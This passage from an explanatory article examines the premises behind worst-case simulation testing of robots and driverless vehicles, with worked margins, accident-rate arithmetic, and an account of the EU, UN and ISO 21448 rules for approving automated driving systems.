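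This is a good result for finding faults, because more than half of the simulated failures were worth investigating. The second figure matters more for a claim about operation, because even a low failure rate among settings that pass in simulation can account for most of the real failures. Suppose both rates held across 1,000 settings, of which 20 fail in simulation. About 12 of those 20 would fail on the track, but so would about 65 of the other 980, so roughly five in six of the track failures would be in settings that had passed in simulation.

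The rates probably don't hold across a whole range, because researchers choose track cases deliberately and can run only a few. The smallest samples that give these percentages are 8 and 15 runs. With one surprise in 15 runs, the true rate of surprises could be from 0.2 to 32 per cent.

The study suggests that testers should spend some of their track time on settings that passed in simulation, especially those with the smallest margins. If they take only the failures to the track, they will learn where the simulator is too pessimistic but not where it is too optimistic. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied a similar principle in their 2025 paired trials, although their correction applies to an average success rate rather than to the worst setting.

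### Conditions and behaviours outside the test

The second premise fails whenever the robot meets a condition that the search left out. In the door example, the crash happened again on a wetter floor. Widening the friction range would cover wet floors, but not a condition that has no parameter, such as low sunlight shining into the camera.

Nobody can rule out such omissions completely. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on the search for dangerous driving scenarios and knew of no method that completely defines an operational domain. This also makes it harder to decide what to blame for a crash. If the car crashes after another driver does something outrageous, the engineers may call it a weakness in the car or an event outside its domain, depending on where they place a boundary that they never fully specified.

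*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Union's rules for approving driverless vehicles, requires manufacturers to support their parameter values with evidence such as measurements, accident data and studies of how people drive. For critical scenarios, the values should also cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour that is missing from the database. The range should therefore include a pedestrian running at 3 m/s even if everyone in the sample walked.

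The regulation also requires the vehicle to recognise the limits of its operational domain, including rain, fog, light levels and road markings, and to stop safely when it reaches them. If this works, the tester no longer has to assume that the vehicle stays within the tested conditions, which is part of the second premise. But it works only for conditions that the vehicle can detect in time, and a robot, for example, may not detect that a tile is wet until it slips.

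The third premise is that the test objectives cover the behaviour that matters in operation. A robot that copes with every closing door may still walk into a child. The flow method can't detect a missing objective because it starts from the behaviour the tester wrote down.

The EU regulation includes an example of a systematic list, with nine kinds of objects and signals, from vehicles and pedestrians to debris and traffic lights, and ten events for vehicles alone. A second table matches events to responses. For example, the car should decelerate or stop when a lead vehicle turns. A tester could use such a table to write a test objective for each row that needs a hard decision.

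Even a complete table covers events one at a time, but Zhang and colleagues describe how harm usually requires several to coincide. For example, glare makes the camera miss the car in front, the software that tracks objects over time fails to fill in the missing detection, and that car happens to be close. On an empty road, the same glare would do no harm. A system could pass a test of glare and a test of short following distances, yet fail when the two are combined. This is an argument for making glare a search parameter in the car-following test, although the number of such combinations soon exceeds any simulation budget.

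### Changes after the test

The fifth premise may not hold, because engineers often change a system after testing it. They update its software, replace a camera or mount a sensor at a slightly different angle. Parts also wear out. The repaired robot has so little margin that a slightly higher processor load could make it crash again.

Some systems also keep learning after deployment, and Song and colleagues note that such a system may respond differently to the same input. Its test results can therefore stop being valid, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen.

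After an update, as after a repair, engineers need to rerun the old worst case and then search again, because the new version may fail somewhere else. For example, lowering the resolution of the robot's camera to speed it up might fix the late stop at the closing door but cause a new failure with a glass door.

The EU regulation requires the vehicle to log its software version with each important event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, and the manufacturer to notify the authority of changes to the sensors or their installation. Investigators can use these records to find out which version was running when a vehicle crashed, but the records don't make an old test valid for a new version.

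### When the hardest test covers the easier ones

The argument for worst-case testing is that a robot that can stop for a door shutting half a metre away on a slippery floor can surely stop for one shutting a metre away on a dry floor. The tester can therefore use the budget for the hardest fair test and assume the robot would pass the easier ones. The argument also applies outside the constrained test, since most doors in a real building will be easier than the tester's door.

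The argument is valid when robustness is *monotonic*, meaning that making a setting harder never raises the score. The formula for the door has this property, so passing one test at the worst corner was enough to show that the repaired robot passes across its whole range.

It stops working when the tester compares settings that are hard in different ways. Suppose a second robot walks at only 1.0 m/s but takes 0.3 seconds to react. Its margin is *d* − 0.30 − 0.051/μ, compared with *d* − 0.15 − 0.1147/μ for the repaired robot. The two robots disagree about which of these tests is harder:

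| Setting | Repaired robot (1.5 m/s, 0.1 s delay) | Slower robot (1.0 m/s, 0.3 s delay) |
|---|---|---|
| Door shuts at 0.36 m, friction 0.6 | +0.019 m, pass | −0.025 m, crash |
| Door shuts at 0.50 m, friction 0.3 | −0.032 m, crash | +0.030 m, pass |

The repaired robot needs grip because it walks fast. The slower robot reacts late, so it needs distance. If a tester reused the first robot's worst case as a standard test, the second robot would pass despite its fault. Each system therefore needs its own search for worst cases, although a shared list of hard cases is still useful for comparing systems.

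Conditions that are normally easier can also be harder for a particular system. Driving slowly is normally easier than driving fast, but Caltech's van Alice failed in a slow turn because the limit on its steering applied at low speed. Engineers who tested only fast turns would have missed this failure. Discrete decisions make such reversals more likely. For example, a door that shuts early may send the robot down a different corridor, where it may meet a worse problem than the door.

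Meeting one requirement can make it harder to meet another. Under the EU regulation, a car must brake for a pedestrian, but it must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A car that brakes hard for every shadow might do very well in the pedestrian tests and still fail the second requirement. Harder pedestrian tests would not expose this problem, and might encourage engineers to make it worse.

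The monotonic argument is therefore most convincing for a simple physical quantity, within one branch of the robot's decisions, and for one requirement. The tester can check its assumption by running a random sample of easier settings. Any failure disproves the assumption, though finding none can't prove it.

### Why a worst case is not an accident rate

An accident rate depends on how often dangerous situations occur, and a search for the worst case doesn't measure that. For the door, the rate is

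crashes per hour = doors that shut in front of the robot per hour × the share of those encounters that end in a crash.

Suppose the robot crashes 1 per cent of the times a door shuts in front of it. In a quiet warehouse where this happens once in 1,000 hours, it will crash about once in 100,000 hours. In a hospital where this happens ten times an hour, the same robot, with the same worst case, will crash about once every ten hours.

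If random runs match the distribution of conditions in the building, they can estimate how often the robot crashes, but only for one kind of encounter. An overall crash rate requires the same calculation for people, stairs and everything else the robot might hit, and most crashes may come from a situation that no test objective covered.

Measuring the rate directly avoids these assumptions but takes a very long time. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for cars, buses, coaches and trucks. Manufacturers may justify other measures. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below this target, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. A thousand vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years, during which their software would probably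 change many times.

Worst-case tests can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, while accident statistics can show whether the remaining faults are tolerable. Regulators ask for both partly because neither is a good substitute for the other.

### How the EU rules use scenario tests

The EU regulation applies to driverless vehicles on set routes or in set areas and to automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without a driver. Approval combines traffic scenarios, an assessment of the safety design together with an audit of the manufacturer, physical tests, checks on the simulator, and reports from vehicles in use. Each of the five premises has some counterpart:

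| Premise | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| The simulator matches reality | Evidence of its accuracy and limits, and physical tests that it can't replace |
| The ranges cover the operational domain | A declared domain, evidence for the chosen values, and a safe stop at the boundary |
| The objectives cover what matters | A minimum set of scenarios, and a documented method for generating more |
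| The search reached the worst case | Test values chosen by the authority, and a safety argument for untested conditions |
| The deployed system is the tested one | Software identifiers, notice of sensor changes, audits and reports from the road |

The fourth row is the weakest match. The authority picks combinations of values, such as the car's speed and the position of an obstacle, and can add scenarios of its own. This keeps the manufacturer from preparing for one known test, much as the Caltech group hides the test objective from the designers. But a person who picks a few dozen combinations is unlikely to find a failure that occurs only in a small part of the range. A falsification search could find better combinations to test, and the rules allow one because the manufacturer may choose how to generate additional scenarios.

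The regulation also contains its own version of a fair test. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision only if it has enough time. *Time to collision* is the time before the two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed. For a car with seated, belted passengers, the values in the regulation follow the formula

time to collision = *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 6 is the assumed braking in m/s², the 0.1 is the delay before the brakes respond, and the 0.3 is the time they take to reach full force. At a difference of 60 km/h, this gives 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. The track tests include cut-ins on both sides of the line, because the car should still reduce the harm when it can't avoid the crash.

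This calculation is similar to the one for the reference robot's stopping distance and has the same weakness on a slippery surface. The regulation applies the limit in all weather, but braking at 6 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.61. On an icy road with a coefficient of 0.25, a car can't meet the limit by braking, whatever the difference in speed. Its manufacturer would have to rely on steering or exclude icy roads from the operational domain.

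The rules for simulators require more than a good match on a few runs. The manufacturer has to document the simulator's assumptions, its sources of uncertainty and the data used to validate it, and show that the people who use it understand its limits. The manufacturer must also be able to repeat exactly a simulation that includes randomness. Approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on public roads, where these are relevant to the vehicle's domain.

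The audit examines the manufacturer rather than the vehicle. The manufacturer must have a *safety management system*, meaning procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting the vehicle throughout its life. The certificate for that system lasts at most three years. In effect, the regulation requires the manufacturer to be ready for problems that tests before approval will miss.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed tests for automated valet parking. EU law had limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations of each type per year, and the European Commission wanted technical rules in place before lifting that limit for valet parking. In one test, the examiner places the smallest object that the car must detect in up to eight difficult spots, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp. These hard cases are designed by hand,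 like those on the DARPA course.

The new rules also remove the fairness line for valet parking. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. With the braking figures from the cut-in rule, a car at 30 km/h needs about 8 metres to stop. If a child could step out from behind a pillar 3 metres ahead, the car would have to slow to about 17 km/h before it reached the pillar. Such a strict rule makes the car drive more cautiously in situations where the test would otherwise be unfair, which is reasonable in a car park but might bring traffic on a main road to a halt.

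### The new UN rules and ISO 21448

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving, each under a different international agreement and with different legal effects.

The first is a global technical regulation. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, Japan and the EU, established it by consensus on 24 June, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It doesn't automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give its reasons if it decides it can't.

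The second, draft UN Regulation No. 185, covers the approval of vehicles. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect that month.

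Both texts give scenario tests a smaller role than the EU regulation does. According to the March session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail criteria. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, describes the safety case as central to the rules. Authorities would judge whether the simulator and other test environments were suitable, and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

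This format suits the result of a constrained search quite well, because a safety case has to state its claims and assumptions. A manufacturer could present the worst case found, its margin and the evidence for each of the five premises. However, a weak premise in a long document is easier to miss than a failed track test, so much will depend on how closely the authorities read it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance meant to help them apply the rules consistently was still a draft in spring 2026, with a revised version due in September.

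ISO 21448 is a technical standard, not a law, on the *safety of the intended functionality*. It covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle the situation, as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in glare. It was published as a preliminary specification, ISO/PAS 21448, in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. The original EU regulation requires assessors to know the preliminary version.

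The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Falsification is useful mainly for scenarios that are hazardous and unknown. Once the search finds a fair failure, engineers know about the scenario and can repair the system or restrict its use. The search can't measure how many unknown hazards remain, particularly those that involve a condition or behaviour nobody included in the test. The monitoring rules therefore matter even for a system that has passed every test. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation (FIA), similarly describes the UN rules as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".
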